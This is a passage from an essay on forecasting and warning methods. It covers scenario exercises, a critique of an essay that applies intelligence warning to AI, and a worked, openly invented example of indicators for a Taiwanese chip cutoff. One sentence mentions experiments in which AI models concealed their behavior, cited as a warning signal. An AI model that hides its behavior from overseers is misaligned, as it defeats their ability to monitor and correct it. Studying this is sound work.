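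### Scenario exercises

Scenario exercises can help a group find questions worth asking. The group writes out several possible futures step by step, or acts them out with players representing governments and companies, and asks at each step how the people affected would react.

Building scenarios is a poor way to estimate probabilities. Artner and colleagues cite two experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which it made predictions less accurate. A likely reason is that a detailed story feels more probable than it is. If a story has five steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has only a 33% chance. Mellers and colleagues trained some forecasters to imagine more possibilities while avoiding such errors. Those forecasters predicted more accurately than people with no training, but not more accurately than people trained in probability.

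Defenders of scenarios reply that intelligence agencies use them to show leaders a range of futures, not to predict one. There is a little evidence for this benefit. In a small sample of intelligence reports, Artner and colleagues found that those using structured techniques generally considered a wider range of outcomes, but this may be because more careful authors were more likely to use these techniques.

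The AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing "AI 2027". The resulting story contained far more politics than most AI forecasts, but the project later said its biggest error was misjudging public attention to AI. People who follow AI closely may have trouble playing people who do not, so an exercise about data centers would need someone who has attended a zoning hearing.

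### Applying warning methods to AI

Sentinel, a small forecasting group led by Nuño Sempere, continuously searches the news for early signs of large catastrophes and publishes a weekly roundup with its forecasters' probabilities. The roundup helps safety organizations find evidence and takes only a few minutes to read. To judge how much Sentinel catches, someone would have to compare its alerts with the important developments it missed. Because Sentinel focuses on catastrophes, it is a better source on Taiwan than on electricity rates.

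A 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum applies the methods of intelligence warning to AI. It compares the present to the months before Pearl Harbor and September 11, when officials had signals but no framework for combining them. The essay recommends judging AI systems by their abilities, because their intentions are unclear, and working out the worst plausible course of events. It also recommends making explicit the assumption that progress will stay gradual enough for oversight to keep up, and having governments decide in advance how to respond when AI reaches particular thresholds.

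The advice to decide in advance is good, but nearly all of the author's signals come from inside the field. They are mainly scores on software tests, along with measures of AI output and experiments in which models concealed their behavior. The author extends the trend on one of these tests to estimate when AI might do most leading AI research, and arrives at 2027 to 2030. An analyst who followed this advice would watch the subject that AI safety organizations already watch most closely.

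The author also calls advanced chip factories a chokepoint, but treats them as a way for governments to control AI and lists no signs that the chip supply might fail. The case for urgency is that monitoring wastes little effort if the danger is small and could prevent a catastrophe if it is large, but that argument would justify monitoring almost anything.

### A worked example for a cutoff of Taiwanese chips

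A nonprofit with 30 employees that does alignment research on rented computers might worry about losing the supply of chips from Taiwan. It could begin with the assumption behind its plans: "Until the end of 2028, we can rent as much computing power as we use now for no more than 1.5 times today's price." Existing chips would keep working after a cutoff, but everyone would be bidding for them.

The staff define a cutoff as a drop of at least half in Taiwan's exports of advanced chips that begins in 2027 and lasts at least a month. They estimate a 6% chance of a cutoff. They choose four indicators and estimate how likely each is to cross its threshold if a cutoff is coming and if one is not. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

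| Indicator and threshold | If a cutoff is coming | If not | Chance of a cutoff after crossing | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rental price of the chips it uses rises 30% above the three-month average | 30% | 15% | 11% | Run the experiments that need the most computing power first |
| Public forecasts of an invasion or blockade stay at double their starting level for two weeks | 50% | 10% | 24% | Reserve six months of computing power |
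| Chinese civilian ferries leave commercial service for longer than in any past exercise | 60% | 10% | 28% | Copy essential models and data to the nonprofit's own machines, and arrange to share a university's computers |
| Marine insurers add the waters around Taiwan to their list of dangerous areas | 30% | 3% | 39% | Adopt a budget with half the computing power and review every project |

The fourth column follows from the others. The staff start with odds of 6 to 94. The forecasts are five times as likely to cross their threshold if a cutoff is coming than if one isn't, so crossing it changes the odds to 30 to 94, a probability of about 24%.

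A warning should trigger an action only if the threatened event is likely enough to justify the action's cost. Suppose a nonprofit could reserve computing power for an extra $40,000, which would prevent half of a $500,000 loss if its access were cut off. The reservation is worth buying if the chance of a cutoff is above 16%, so the nonprofit should buy it at 24% but not at 6%. Reordering experiments costs almost nothing, so a much weaker sign can justify it.

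If the indicators were independent, at least one would cross its threshold in about a third of the years without a cutoff, and all four would miss about one cutoff in ten. But they overlap. Forecasters also watch the ferries, so the staff should not treat those two indicators as separate confirmations when both cross. An earthquake could close the chip factories without moving any ferries, and the price of computing power might rise only after the damage was done. The staff should therefore be only somewhat reassured when no indicator has crossed its threshold.

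The operations manager, who already buys the computing power, is responsible for the list and can take the actions for prices and forecasts without approval. A named deputy checks the list when the manager is away. The outside reader should be someone who studies the Chinese military or the chip trade and is free to say that the whole plan is mistaken. Every three months, the reader explains how a cutoff could happen without crossing any of these thresholds, and the director replies in writing.

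Setting this up might take 30 hours, including a three-hour meeting of six people. A half-hour check in each of 50 weeks takes 25 hours, and four quarterly reviews with three employees take 18. False alarms would add about eight hours in an average quiet year if each took 20 hours to investigate. The total is 81 hours, or about 0.15% of the working time of 30 people. The organization would also pay the outside reader $3,200 for 16 hours of work at $200 an hour.

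At the end of the year, the manager scores the forecasts and reviews whether to keep each indicator. Anyone who wants to raise a threshold must give a written reason before the indicator crosses it. This is meant to stop staff from repeatedly raising the threshold, as observers of Iran did with the Shah's crackdown.
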